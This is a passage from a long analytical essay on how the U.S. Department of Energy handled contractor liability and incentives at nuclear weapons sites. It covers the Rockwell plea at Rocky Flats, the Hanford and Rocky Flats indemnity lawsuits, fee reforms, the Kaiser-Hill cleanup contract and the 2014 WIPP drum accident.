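In January 1993 a House subcommittee under Howard Wolpe, a Democrat from Michigan, attacked the settlement as too lenient. It learned that the lead trial attorney in Denver had wanted a fine of $20 million to $30 million and guilty pleas from some individuals, while lawyers in Washington had initially thought $1 million to $6 million might be enough. The Justice Department denied treating anyone leniently and later published a long rebuttal. The subcommittee also blamed the DOE's own practices, noting that for much of Rockwell's time at the plant the department had assigned the equivalent of only two full-time employees to environmental oversight. It suggested that Congress consider giving nuclear weapons production to the Defense Department.

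These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The jurors may have been right about what probably happened, and the prosecutors may have been right that a trial jury would not convict. The settlement's treatment of individuals is harder to defend, because the lead attorney on the case believed he could get some of them to plead guilty. By settling, prosecutors also gave up the threat of prison.

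### What the fine was worth

The fine was almost exactly the $18.6 million in award fees Rockwell had earned in fiscal 1987 and 1988. The subcommittee calculated that the company had earned $4 million more than the fine from 1987 to 1989, the period of its crimes. Either way, Rockwell gave back roughly its profit for the years in question and kept its earlier earnings, going back to 1975.

That is a weak deterrent. In 1987, a company that put its chance of being caught at one in ten would have expected to lose less than $2 million, while earning fees of about $9 million a year. The comparison uses the whole fee because Rockwell's own lawsuit claimed that nobody could run the plant without breaking the waste law. If that was true, Rockwell could not have earned any of its fee lawfully.

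The Price-Anderson Act did not help Rockwell here, because it does not cover fines for mishandling chemicals. But the DOE tended to protect its contractors anyway. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1989) found that the Defense Department generally made its contractors pay the costs of breaking the waste law, while the DOE believed it should shield its own. Before the search, Rockwell could reasonably have expected the government to pay any ordinary penalty.

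Rockwell later tried to cancel the plea. A whistleblower had sued the company for overbilling the government at Rocky Flats, and the Justice Department joined the suit. Rockwell argued that the department had promised in the plea agreement to stay out of lawsuits over the plant. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine*, a federal appeals court ruled that the promise did not cover fraud cases and let the plea stand.

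### The firm and its customer

The grand jury's report describes several incidents in enough detail to show what the government and Rockwell each did, though Rockwell never got to answer the report's claims at a trial.

The clearest failure by the DOE involved "pondcrete". From 1986 Rockwell mixed sludge from a waste pond with cement, poured it into cardboard boxes lined with plastic, and stacked the boxes outdoors under tarps. There were more than 17,000 blocks, including those of a similar product made from waste salts. Many never hardened, and the jurors compared them to Play-Doh. Rockwell was to blame for the mixture, which it tried and failed to fix. But when a box first spilled in May 1988, Rockwell told the DOE's managers at the plant and asked for money to build shelters. As defenders of contractors would expect, the DOE refused, would not let Rockwell use other funds to reprocess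 the blocks, and did nothing about the problem until the following April.

Rockwell behaved much worse in February 1989, when chromic acid spilled from one of its buildings and reached the sewage treatment plant. The company sprayed the contaminated water onto a frozen field that drained toward Broomfield's reservoir. It told the DOE two days after the spill. Rockwell ignored a DOE employee's request to stop spraying until someone had identified the substance. State and EPA officials heard about the spill several days later.

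The spraying was part of a longer practice. Rockwell sprayed an average of 68 million gallons of treated wastewater a year onto 17 acres, even during blizzards, when it froze into what the jurors called "ice castles". The manager in charge recommended stopping whenever the ground was frozen, but his superiors overruled him. They had no obvious fee at stake, but a firm at a closed site can protect its reputation by keeping a problem out of sight. According to the jurors, Rockwell was afraid of how the public would react if the water flowed openly into streams that fed local reservoirs.

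The DOE had the power to find out about all this but mostly did not use it. In November 1985 it had about 55 employees at the plant, two of whom worked part-time on safety and the environment. The plant manager who arrived that month signed a long permit application in his first week without reading it. The DOE was responsible for overseeing Rockwell but got most of its information from the company. Rockwell also wrote letters for DOE officials to send to regulators and reporters, and the officials had them retyped on DOE letterhead.

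The best evidence about the DOE's share of the blame comes from what happened after Rockwell left. EG&G, its replacement, promised in its contract to obey the law and did not have Rockwell's history. But it inherited Rockwell's drums and the lack of permitted storage, and the DOE still owned the plant. In September 1990 EG&G reported that it was storing 2,188 drums of mixed residues without a permit. In August 1991, more than a year and a half after EG&G took over, the DOE's lawyer admitted to a federal judge that the plant was still storing waste illegally.

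## Who paid: the Fernald, Hanford and Rocky Flats lawsuits

Rockwell had to pay its criminal fine itself, but when landowners near Rocky Flats sued Rockwell and Dow for damages, the government reimbursed both companies in full. It also covered the operators of Fernald and Hanford when their neighbors sued. These three lawsuits were the first expensive tests of the indemnification the government had been promising its contractors since the 1940s.

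Until then the promise had cost the government almost nothing. By the time Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act in 1988, the government had paid about $1.5 million in claims, according to Brown, including $266,000 after a reactor accident in Idaho in 1961. It had spent $124 billion on the contracts over the previous thirty years. A House committee calculated that claims were a thousandth of one percent of that sum, and concluded that the government saved money by insuring itself.

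### Fernald

National Lead of Ohio ran Fernald, the uranium plant near Cincinnati, for more than thirty years. In 1985 neighbors sued the company over uranium that had escaped from the plant, claiming emotional distress and lower property values. The DOE settled the case in 1989. Brown puts the cost at about $78 million, some of which paid for medical monitoring of residents.

Workers at the plant then brought their own class action. By that time the company had been renamed NLO and, according to GAO's *Managing DOE* (1994), existed only to manage its legal defense under a contract with the DOE. Over fiscal years 1991 to 1993 the DOE paid it $15.7 million, about half of it for outside law firms. Almost $1 million was a fee for managing the litigation, so the contractor profited from its own defense.

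A company whose only business was its own lawsuits could hardly have paid $78 million. Its parent might have paid if a court had held it responsible, but the government's backing probably did matter to the victims in this case.

### Hanford and the defense of following orders

People who had lived downwind of Hanford began suing in large numbers in 1990, after a study the DOE had set up showed how large the releases of the 1940s had been. They sued DuPont, General Electric and three later operators. Most had thyroid disease, which they blamed on radioactive iodine. According to Exchange Monitor, the companies' lawyers counted as many as 5,000 claimants at the peak, and the plaintiffs' lawyers counted about 3,550.

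The companies argued that they were immune because they had done what the government told them to. The Supreme Court had recognized this "government contractor defense" in June 1988, in a case about a military helicopter. People generally cannot sue the government over its policy decisions, and the Court saw little sense in letting them sue a manufacturer for following the government's specifications.

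Some facts favored the Hanford companies. According to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008), the main appeals ruling in the case, GE asked the AEC for longer cooling times, which would have cut the iodine emissions, and the AEC refused. Defenders of contractors would expect that refusal, though the AEC accepted longer cooling within a few years.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused the defense partly because it was too new. Courts assume that Congress writes laws with well-established legal rules in mind, and the helicopter ruling was less than two months old when Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act. This argument is weak because it depends on an accident of timing, and some lower courts had already recognized versions of the defense for years.

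The other, much stronger reason is that Congress had promised to pay contractors' liabilities partly so that victims would be compensated. If a contractor could escape liability because it worked for the government, there would be no liability to indemnify and the victims would get nothing. Addicott had made the same argument about this lawsuit a decade earlier in *Double Indemnity for Operators of Nuclear Facilities* (1997).

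The ruling gave contractors little new reason to resist a dangerous order, because they paid nothing whether they won or lost. But it put the cost on the government, which had given the orders. The government would probably have escaped liability in a direct suit, as it did over the Nevada fallout, so the indemnity worked as a partial waiver of its immunity.

The companies also said they had stayed within the government's safety limits. Courts generally agree that a nuclear operator is not liable for releases within binding federal limits, which gives contractors a reason to want such limits and to obey them. But in the 1940s Hanford had only "tolerance doses" that the Chicago scientists had worked out, such as one rad (a unit of radiation absorbed by tissue) a day to the thyroid. The Ninth Circuit treated these as internal site rules without the force of law.

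Finally, the companies asked for an exception that protects people legally required to do dangerous work. The judges called this a close question but turned them down because nobody had been legally required to run Hanford, which DuPont had at first declined to do.

### Proving what caused an illness

The companies were now strictly liable, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove negligence. They still had to prove that Hanford had made them ill, and most of the remaining litigation was about that.

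Suppose that 100 people in a district would have developed a thyroid disease anyway, and that radiation causes 40 more cases. Nobody can tell which patients are which, so the chance that radiation caused any one patient's illness is 40 in 140, or 29 percent. More generally, if exposure multiplies the risk by R, and all the extra cases are people who would otherwise have stayed well, the chance is

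(R − 1)/R,

which passes one half only when R is greater than 2. A court that requires each plaintiff to show that radiation was more likely than not the cause, and has only these statistics to go on, will therefore reject all 140 claims. The defendant pays nothing for 40 illnesses it caused.

The trial judge had dismissed plaintiffs who could not show a dose large enough to double their risk. The Ninth Circuit reinstated their claims in 2002, letting them try to prove their cases with other evidence. But its later ruling confirmed that plaintiffs had to show they would not have fallen ill but for Hanford. The court also barred people who were not yet ill from claiming the cost of medical monitoring, which the Fernald settlement had provided.

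Both sides agreed to try a few typical cases first, hoping the verdicts would help them settle the rest. They chose twelve plaintiffs, and six reached a jury in 2005. Studies had linked thyroid disease to doses of 100 rads or more, and some suggested that 40 might be enough for one kind. None of the plaintiffs had received more than 100, and many had received less than 40. The jury awarded $227,508 and $317,251 to two people with thyroid cancer. Three plaintiffs lost, and the sixth lost on a retrial. The Ninth Circuit later overturned three of the four defeats because the trial court had made mistakes about evidence.

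The last large group of plaintiffs settled in 2015 on confidential terms, 25 years after the first complaint. The Spokesman-Review's *Hanford downwinders legal battle is closing* describes one earlier offer that became public: $150,000 for thyroid cancer, $40,000 for an underactive thyroid and $10,000 for thyroid nodules, for people whose estimated dose was high enough. King (2015) reported that many other plaintiffs had dropped out with nothing. The government had agreed to repay the contractors for their legal costs and any damages.

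Some of those who got nothing may have had no valid claim. A federal study costing more than $20 million, published in 1999, found no evidence of extra thyroid disease among people who had been children downwind of Hanford. Such a study can miss a small increase, but the result makes it hard to argue that thousands of sick people lost only because of legal obstacles.

### Cook v. Rockwell

Merilyn Cook and other landowners near Rocky Flats avoided the problem of proving illness by suing over their property. They filed a class action against Rockwell and Dow in 1990. They claimed trespass, because plutonium had fallen on their land, and nuisance, because the health risk interfered with their use of it.

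The trial began in October 2005, and in February 2006 the jury awarded $554 million, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Berger Montague (*Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation*). With interest, the judgment entered in 2008 came to about $726 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury's damages award was the largest ever in Colorado, according to The American Lawyer's *Big Suits* (2008).

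Punitive damages would not have cost the companies anything either. Most of the plutonium had escaped before 1988, when Congress barred such awards against indemnified contractors. The Department of Energy's *Other Major Litigation of Direct Interest to DOE* (2008), a memo on pending cases, states that the department had to cover any liability a court imposed on the two companies.

A federal appeals court threw out the verdict in 2010. It held that to win under the Price-Anderson Act, the landowners had to prove a "nuclear incident", which meant showing that plutonium had damaged their property or deprived them of its use, not just that a health risk had lowered its price.

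The landowners then accepted that they could not prove a nuclear incident and relied on ordinary Colorado nuisance law. The companies replied that the Act barred such a claim. On that view, a plaintiff who alleged a nuclear incident but failed to prove it would recover nothing, even if the contractor had caused a lesser harm that state law would normally make it pay for.

In 2015 Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, rejected the companies' argument and held that the Act does not block "a state law nuisance claim when a nuclear incident is asserted but unproven". He also refused to order a second trial, saying he could imagine "only injustice" coming from it, according to RT Specialty's *Appeals Court Backs Claim under State Law in Colorado's Rocky Flats Case*. The ruling revived the nuisance verdict and put the companies under pressure to settle. Other courts have been reluctant to follow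 it. In 2021 one federal appeals court called the case "unique" and held that the Act displaces state-law claims over nuclear incidents.

Gorsuch's ruling raised the question of whether the indemnity applied, because the Act covers liability arising from a nuclear incident and these plaintiffs had conceded that they could not prove one. Dow was still sure that it would not have to pay. But when the parties settled in May 2016, the DOE said only that it was liable for some claims, and its spokesman could not tell the Associated Press (2016) whether it would repay the full amount.

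The Treasury reimbursed the whole $375 million Rocky Flats settlement in January 2017, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama Administration Paid $375M Settlement to Dow, Boeing in Its Final Week*, and a DOE official cited the Price-Anderson Act as the reason. The contractors were therefore protected even for harm that fell short of what the plaintiffs had to prove under the Act.

The settlement was for $375 million. *Rocky Flats Case Settled* (2016), a statement by Rockwell Automation, which had inherited Rockwell's liability, gives that total and puts the company's own share at $243.75 million, leaving $131.25 million for Dow. The DOE and the account of the Treasury payment give the same total, so Brown's figure of about $325 million is almost certainly a mistake.

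The landowners received much less than that. The court awarded their lawyers $150 million, according to Law360. Before distribution costs, the remaining $225 million averages $15,000 for each of roughly 15,000 people, many of whom had died by then.

### A joint defense at public expense

In all these cases, the government paid for the defense as well as the damages. The DOE could have taken over the defense, but it usually let the contractors hire their own lawyers. It approved their choice of law firm, and any settlement needed its consent. At Hanford it also had a contractual right to direct the defense, though it was not a party to the case.

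Spending on lawyers was high and poorly controlled. GAO estimated that DOE spent about $40 million defending contractors in fiscal 1992. In one month that year, 62 outside attorneys and 44 legal assistants from ten firms worked on the Hanford case, at a cost of more than $455,000. Thirteen years later, the jury awards at Hanford totaled only about $545,000.

The DOE had no rules about which of its contractors' legal expenses it would pay. Law firms flew senior partners first class, billed for dinners at $95 a head and charged up to 25 cents a page for photocopying, while other federal bodies paid no more than 8 cents. Contractors had little reason to question these bills because the DOE paid them. After GAO complained, the DOE issued guidelines, and its spending on outside litigation had fallen to just over $25 million in fiscal 1995, according to GAO's *Managing DOE* (1996).

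GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003), a later audit covering every kind of lawsuit against DOE contractors, found that the department reimbursed them $330.5 million between October 1997 and March 2003. Of this, $249.4 million was for legal costs and $81.1 million for judgments and settlements, a ratio of about three to one. More than half of the 1,895 cases were workers' compensation claims, so the ratio is weak evidence about radiation suits. The contractors themselves paid about $12 million, less than four percent of the total.

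Edward Markey, the Massachusetts congressman who had asked for the audit, said that paying contractors' legal costs gave them little incentive to obey the law, according to HeraldNet. The DOE did refuse to pay if a contractor's managers had acted with willful misconduct or in bad faith, or had failed to use prudent business judgment. It also refused to pay when a contractor was liable for defrauding the government.

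The claim that indemnity lets the state and the contractor fight victims together, with public money, is therefore largely correct. Plaintiffs' lawyers in both the Hanford and Rocky Flats cases complained of "scorched-earth" tactics. But any well-insured company has a similar arrangement, because its insurer pays the lawyers and usually decides when to settle. The DOE also had a sound financial reason to fight. Paying 5,000 Hanford claimants an average of $40,000 each would have cost $200 million, so spending tens of millions of dollars to test the claims could have saved money.

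Unlike an ordinary insurer, the government had ordered the work that led to the claims, and it could classify the documents the plaintiffs needed.

### What the low payouts measure

The $1.5 million the government had paid by 1988 understates the harm its contractors had done by then. Fernald and Rocky Flats later cost it $453 million, about three hundred times as much, mostly for pollution that had already happened. The earlier total was small largely because few people had sued, as many did not know about the releases. About 88 percent of Hanford's iodine emissions occurred between 1944 and 1946, more than forty years before the lawsuits.

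Filing deadlines defeated the claims of some people who did find out. Guttman describes a New Mexico mother who sued over releases from Los Alamos six years after her daughter, who had had brain cancer since infancy, died at 21. State law allowed three years. A federal appeals court acknowledged that such a rule could be unjust, since radiation injuries may stay hidden for years, but said it was up to Congress to change it.

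A recent accident suggests that the cost of a release depends heavily on whether people know about it. In May 2019 a subcontractor working for Los Alamos broke open a sealed cesium source at the University of Washington. At most 1.25 curies escaped, but more than 200 people had to move out of their laboratories, and the Department of Energy puts the total cost at about $150 million. Hanford's iodine releases in the 1940s were hundreds of thousands of times larger in curies, though cesium stays radioactive for much longer. The cesium accident cost so much partly because everyone knew at once what had happened, where, and who had caused it.

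The low payouts are better evidence that indemnity has been cheap for the government. The Department of Energy argues that it has paid less since 1998 than it would have spent on insurance. It estimates that insurance would have cost $30 million to $120 million a year, if anyone had been willing to sell it. Over 24 years that comes to between $720 million and $2.9 billion. Rocky Flats and the cesium accident together cost $525 million. The comparison leaves out the government's legal costs, which insurers often cover, and nobody outside the case knows what the Hanford settlements cost. At the low end of the range, the saving could be small or negative.

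### Whether indemnity secured compensation

The DOE also argues that indemnity guarantees victims "full and prompt" compensation. It did guarantee that somebody could pay. That mattered less at Rocky Flats, where Dow could have paid its share without help, than it might have at Fernald. The indemnity mattered most at Hanford, because without it the court would have lost its best reason for refusing the contractor defense, and the plaintiffs might have had nobody to sue.

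The compensation was not prompt. Fernald took four years, and the other two cases took about 25 years each. The Act's special procedures, such as emergency payments and the waiver of defenses after a very serious accident, suit a sudden, visible disaster, but all three lawsuits concerned releases that had gone on for years and that the neighbors learned about late.

Congress has dealt with the same problem differently for workers at the weapons sites. It passed a law in 2000 that covers them but not their neighbors. Under that law, a worker with an illness that radiation may have caused can receive compensation without proving the cause if the government's records are too poor to settle the question. Guttman wanted Congress to add a similar rule to the Price-Anderson Act, so that contractors and agencies that exposed people without keeping proper records would have to prove they had not caused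 the harm.

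## Contract reform after 1989: safety-weighted fees, fines and the Rocky Flats cleanup

The lawsuits cost the contractors almost nothing, because the government reimbursed them. After the FBI searched Rocky Flats in 1989, the DOE rewrote its contracts to try to put some of the contractors' own money at risk. These reforms tested whether the contractor model's failures came from badly written terms, which better terms should have fixed.

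The DOE first changed the award fee, which had paid Rockwell so well. According to GAO, the department began to require that safety, health and the environment count for at least 51 percent of each evaluation, and that headquarters review every award. In 1991 it made profit-making contractors liable for some of the costs of their negligence. It could also impose the fines that Congress had authorized in 1988. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a new independent panel, began inspecting the weapons sites, though it could only make recommendations to the energy secretary. Over the next two decades the DOE invited competing bids for contracts that some operators had held since the 1940s.

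### EG&G's first rating

EG&G, which replaced Rockwell at Rocky Flats, worked for a fixed fee until April 1991 and then moved to an award fee. Its first rating covered April to June of that year.

A board of senior DOE officials scored EG&G in ten areas. Five of them, worth more than half of the total points, concerned safety, health or the environment. The board gave EG&G 76 points out of 100, or "satisfactory". At that level, the company kept its basic fee of more than $2 million for the quarter but earned no award fee. The board listed 29 significant deficiencies, including many problems that EG&G had not fixed correctly the first time.

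The manager of the DOE's Rocky Flats office, who had the final decision, raised the score to 86, or "good", which brought EG&G an award fee of $1,733,300. Under the DOE's rating plan, "good" meant that a contractor had no significant deficiencies. GAO found that some of the manager's reasons contradicted the board's findings. He praised EG&G's efforts to build a safety culture, which the board had found insufficiently effective, and the attitude of its managers, who the board had found fixed problems only when the DOE told them to. He also gave the company credit for delivering non-nuclear products on time and for better press coverage.

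He argued in his defense that the board had measured EG&G against absolute standards that no contractor could have met in a plant in that condition, and had given too little credit for progress. That is a fair point about a company eighteen months into cleaning up after Rockwell. His handling of the 51 percent rule is harder to defend. He raised the total without changing any of the ten underlying scores, so nobody could work out how much of the fee depended on safety. He told GAO that the fee met the requirement because everything EG&G did at the plant related to safety, directly or indirectly.

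Headquarters reviewed the award, but the office whose consent the manager needed, Defense Programs, was responsible for weapons production. It supported him fully. DOE's safety office objected that his reasons did not justify the higher fee, but its role was only advisory. GAO looked at a single quarter, so the episode may not be typical. Still, it happened at the plant whose scandal had prompted the new rules, in the first quarter in which EG&G could earn an award fee.

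### Charging contractors for their own negligence

For more than forty years the government had reimbursed contractors for fines, damaged equipment and waste, unless a top manager had acted in bad faith or with willful misconduct. Under the 1991 rule the DOE could refuse to pay these "avoidable costs" if they resulted from negligence by anyone working for the contractor or its subcontractors. The rule limited a contractor's liability to the fees it had earned in the period, much like the cap in Metzenbaum's last amendment. It also raised fees to compensate contractors for the new risk.

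The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Implementation of the Accountability Rule* (1994) covers the rule's first year. Fees on five contracts rose by $22.8 million, or about 52 percent, on top of an adjustment for inflation. The contractors reported avoidable costs of $975,810, on contracts worth $3.7 billion that year. That total excludes incidents at Rocky Flats, whose cost EG&G had not yet calculated. The DOE therefore paid about $23 in extra fees for every dollar of avoidable cost the contractors reported. Performance ratings fell slightly on three of the five contracts and barely moved on the other two. The DOE's manager at Oak Ridge complained that one contractor's work had declined over six months but that the new fee schedule obliged him to pay it about $8 million more.

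The DOE relied mainly on contractors to report their own negligence, and most of what they reported was trivial. One contractor's staff spent about $40,000 investigating $1,471 of damage from a bullet hole in a guard building's window. DOE staff identified a possible avoidable cost that EG&G had not reported, a $10 million overrun on a waste project.

These figures don't prove that the rule failed, because a good deterrent would also produce few avoidable costs, and the DOE had no earlier data to compare them with. But most of the fee increase went into the basic fee, which contractors received for satisfactory work, so that part gave them no reason to be more careful. The inspector general recommended that the DOE stop extending the rule to more contractors until it had compared the costs with the benefits. The DOE agreed to make the comparison but not to stop extending the rule in the meantime.

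### Kaiser-Hill's first contract

Rocky Flats never made another trigger, and by 1995 the job was to clean up the site. Officials estimated at the time that the cleanup would take 70 years and cost $35 billion, according to Government Executive's *Rocky Flats cleanup contract called model for future federal efforts* (2005). Kaiser-Hill, a joint venture of two engineering companies, replaced EG&G in July 1995. Its contract was an early example of a further reform, in which the DOE paid for specific results instead of rating a contractor's general performance.

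Many of the results were badly chosen. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Contractor Incentive Programs at the Rocky Flats Environmental Technology* (1997) questioned about $6.9 million in fees for meeting weak targets. In one three-month period, Kaiser-Hill earned $339,774 for venting 1,204 drums that contained potentially explosive gases. In the next three months, it earned $666,353 for venting about 600, because the DOE had set a lower target and a higher price.

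The safety targets were no better. Kaiser-Hill received $60,920 for meeting a target to cut safety violations by a tenth in a building that had had none the previous quarter. It received another $584,240 for finding its own violations, although the DOE had found three that the company missed and the contract withheld the fee if there were more than two. The company had written the first set of targets itself, as part of its bid.

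A separate scheme gave Kaiser-Hill and its employees 35 percent of any savings they proposed. Under it, the DOE paid $4.3 million for workforce cuts, although EG&G had let those workers go just before Kaiser-Hill took over and the DOE had been planning the cuts for months. The DOE's local office replied that the cuts would have come four months later without Kaiser-Hill. It also defended some of the targets, pointing out that a $317,098 fee for holding meetings with regulators had led to the legal agreement that governed the cleanup. That defense has some force, but the DOE's own history of the project, *Rocky Flats Closure Legacy* (2006), concedes that the targets "sometimes worked too well" and rewarded results that conflicted with the contract's ultimate goals.

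### The closure contract

In 2000 the DOE replaced these targets with one large one, which required Kaiser-Hill to remove the plutonium and waste, demolish more than 700 structures and clean the soil. The company's fee depended mostly on the total cost and partly on the completion date. According to GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006), it would earn $340 million if it met the targets for cost and date, up to $460 million if it beat them, and $130 million even if it missed them badly.

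Few people expected Kaiser-Hill to finish the Rocky Flats cleanup early. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup* (2001) judged that the company was unlikely to meet the DOE's closure date of December 2006, and Kaiser-Hill estimated at the time that it would finish more than three years later than it did.

| | Completion | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 1995 | After 70 years | $35 billion |
| Target in the 2000 contract | December 2006 to March 2007 | $4.0–4.2 billion from 2000, before the fee |
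| GAO's forecast in 2001 | Probably after December 2006 | $7.5 billion from 1995, if finished on time |
| Result | October 13, 2005 | About $3.6 billion from 2000, before the fee; about $7.7 billion from 1995, with fees |

The popular comparison of the final cost with $35 billion makes the contract look better than it was. The final cost is unremarkable next to GAO's forecast, though GAO stated the final figure in 2005 dollars and the two may not cover exactly the same items. The completion date is more impressive, and so is the $530 million that the Department of Energy says was saved against the contract's own target.

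Kaiser-Hill earned $510 million, $170 million above its target fee, so it kept roughly a third of what it saved. The government kept the rest, which puts the contract between the fixed-price and pure cost-plus contracts in Laffont and Tirole's model. Whatever is true of the weapons laboratories, Kaiser-Hill clearly responded to financial incentives. By 2003 it was confident of earning the maximum fee, and officials noticed that it had stopped pushing to save more time or money. They raised the maximum by $100 million, and the company found another $129 million in savings, for which it received $49 million.

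The contractor also passed about a fifth of its incentive fee on to the workforce, through bonuses that depended on cost, schedule and safety. Workers found quicker methods. For instance, wiping a contaminated glovebox with a cerium nitrate solution removed enough plutonium that they could ship the glovebox whole as low-level waste, instead of having to cut it up while wearing protective suits.

### Speed and safety

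Injury rates at Rocky Flats fell even though the contract paid Kaiser-Hill to finish a dangerous job quickly and cheaply, the kind of incentive that critics of fees warn against. When Kaiser-Hill arrived, the site had 7.6 recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. By the end of 2004 it had 0.9, while the construction industry averaged 6.4. The rate of cases in which a worker missed time on the job fell from 4.6 to 0.2.

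The improvement was not automatic. In the closure contract's first year, the number and severity of safety violations worried the DOE. Kaiser-Hill responded with a plan that involved its top managers, had workers help analyze each job's hazards in advance, and trained them in a mock contaminated workspace.

The company had a financial reason to do so. The DOE planned to spend $657 million a year on the site, or about $12.6 million a week. If an accident stopped all work for a week while the bills continued, and the company bore a third of the cost, it would lose roughly $4 million in fees. That is about five times what Rockwell would have lost in a year from a ten-point drop in its safety marks.

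How well this incentive works depends on how likely somebody is to stop the work. It gives a contractor a reason to prevent accidents that would close the site, but also a reason to keep quiet about hazards that would close it. Injury rates are little help in detecting such concealment, just as Savannah River's long record without lost workdays was little help in judging its reactors. The injury figures gave no warning of the glovebox fire that broke out in Building 371 in May 2003.

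Kaiser-Hill could also have saved money by leaving plutonium in the ground. One obstacle was that the company did not decide how clean the site had to be. The original agreement called for action where soil contained more than 651 picocuries of plutonium per gram. Neighbors objected, and the DOE paid for an independent study supervised by a panel of community representatives. The DOE, the EPA and Colorado eventually settled on 50 picocuries per gram for the top three feet of soil. They accepted much higher levels further down, and they assumed that nobody would live on the site, because Congress had decided to make it a wildlife refuge.

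The other was that EPA and state officials were on the site continuously, watching workers remove soil and asking for changes on the spot. Colorado had at least 14 days to review each document but sometimes replied the same day. Regulators who work that fast and that closely with a contractor may miss things or grow too friendly. The tighter soil limit suggests that they had not simply given in. Only 25 of the 58 local board members GAO surveyed replied, but most of those were satisfied with how the DOE had involved them.

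GAO found that the company's controls on its soil data were sound, but that the DOE had never independently assessed the data, although its agreement with the regulators required it to. The DOE also did not finish an independent check of the company's scans for remaining radioactivity, and had no record of why.

### The drum from Los Alamos

Some of the waste from Rocky Flats went to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where workers bury plutonium-contaminated material 2,150 feet under the New Mexico desert. On February 14, 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst there. The laboratory had packed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter to soak up liquid, and the mixture slowly heated until the drum failed. Radioactive material escaped into the underground air and contaminated a ventilation shaft, and 21 workers received low doses of radiation.

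The contract to run Los Alamos was by then a product of the reforms. The DOE had put it out to bid after years of security lapses and accounting scandals under the University of California. In 2006 it went to Los Alamos National Security, a consortium of the university, Bechtel and two other companies, for a much larger fee.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE's weapons branch, cut the consortium's fee much more deeply than Rockwell's had been cut. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) credits the consortium with all 127 of its main weapons milestones and rates its weapons work "Very Good", but rates its operations "Unsatisfactory", mainly because of the waste. The consortium received $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million, or about 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor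 loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). Rockwell had kept about 80 percent of its fee in 1988. NNSA also revoked a one-year contract extension that the consortium had already earned, according to a report republished by the Los Alamos Study Group.

James Conca, a nuclear waste specialist, told the newspaper that the penalty was an overreaction to one person's mistake and a trivial amount of radiation, and that taking 90 percent of the laboratory's profit "doesn't fix anything". But the fee was the consortium's profit, not the laboratory's budget, and the penalty was small compared with the damage. The newspaper estimated that the accident would cost nearly $1 billion, including delays to cleanup work at other sites. The lost fee was about six percent of that, and taxpayers had to cover most of the rest.

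New Mexico also fined the laboratory $36.6 million. The DOE and the consortium together replied that the state had no jurisdiction. The DOE and the state later settled for $74 million, Breaking Energy reported.

Nuclear Waste Partnership, the company that ran the repository, also lost most of its fee. Exchange Monitor's *WIPP Contractor NWP Earns Only 7 Percent of FY'14 Available Fee* reports that it earned $561,266 out of a possible $8.2 million. Since the early 2000s, when the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Regulations* (2001) proposed clearer standards for such cuts, a safety clause has allowed the DOE to reduce a fee after a safety failure. That clause accounted for only about $860,000 of the company's loss. Before applying it, officials had already calculated a fee of $1,425,750, according to the Department of Energy's *FY14 NWP Fee Scorecards*. Many of the targets were impossible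 to meet while the repository was closed.

### The fines

DOE's power to fine contractors has mattered much less than its control of their fees. In 2014 NNSA calculated a penalty of $412,500 for safety violations at Sandia, then waived it because of what the Department of Energy (2014) called "mitigating factors". Sandia's contractor earned about $25 million a year, so the full penalty would have equaled about six days of fees.

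At Los Alamos, NNSA treated the lost fee as a substitute for fines. It cited the consortium for serious worker safety violations at one technical area but accepted the 2014 fee cut "in lieu of" a penalty, according to the Department of Energy (2015). Exchange Monitor reported that NNSA also proposed no fine after investigators found that managers at the plutonium building had no effective response to weaknesses in preventing accidental chain reactions, because it had already cut the fee.

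This makes some sense, since the fee cut was more than a hundred times the Sandia penalty. But a company can lose a year's fee only once, so if an agency waives fines because the fee is gone, further violations that year cost the contractor nothing.

The Department of Energy (DOE) has repeatedly cited the repository's operators. It fined one of them, Washington TRU Solutions, $82,500, partly for failing to correct problems the company knew about. DOE's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2005) proposed another $192,500 after radioactive material got into workers' bodies at a mobile unit the company ran at Livermore. DOE cited the company's successor, Nuclear Waste Partnership, in 2016 over the events of 2014. DOE's *DOE Cites Nuclear Waste Partnership, LLC for Worker Safety and Health Violations* (2022) announced another citation after a waste transporter crushed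 a worker's hand during a test. The Los Alamos consortium received two notices in 2016 alone, one for the drums and one for electrical safety, according to DOE's *Notices of Violation*.

This list of violations is evidence that fines do not deter much, though it is not proof, because the violations were of different kinds and closer inspection of a site produces more notices. Fines this small could hardly have changed the decisions of companies earning millions in fees.

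### Competition among a few firms

Losing the contract should be a stronger threat, if the government has someone else to hire. Hill and Mello (2006), in *Competition*, doubted that it did. They wrote for a disarmament group that opposes much of what Los Alamos does, but their figures come largely from the government's contract data. Nine contractors received half of the DOE's spending in fiscal 2005, and four of the nine had bid together to win the Los Alamos contract. The same companies were one another's partners and subcontractors at other sites. At Miamisburg, Ohio, a cleanup run by BWXT, one of the four, went $70 million over its target without finishing. The DOE brought in CH2M Hill, one of Kaiser-Hill's parents, and BWXT stayed on as its subcontractor.

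Hill and Mello also objected to the new practice of forming a separate company for each contract, which they thought would shield the parent firms from liability. Such a company has few assets of its own, so it closely resembles Shavell's judgment-proof firm unless its parents guarantee its debts.

Competition had one clear benefit, because the larger fee gave the government more money to take away. The DOE could not have cut $57 million from the University of California's old fee at Los Alamos, which was far smaller than that. However, the government paid tens of millions of dollars more each year under the larger fee.

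The revoked extension meant that the consortium's contract would end in October 2017, according to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015). NNSA let the contract continue past that date while the agency held another competition, and a new consortium, Triad National Security, took over in November 2018. The University of California was a partner in both consortia.

### Why the cleanup went better

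The size of the fee does not explain the difference, because both contractors had large fees at stake. Kaiser-Hill's second contract paid it about $90 million a year, and the Los Alamos consortium could have earned $63.4 million in 2014.

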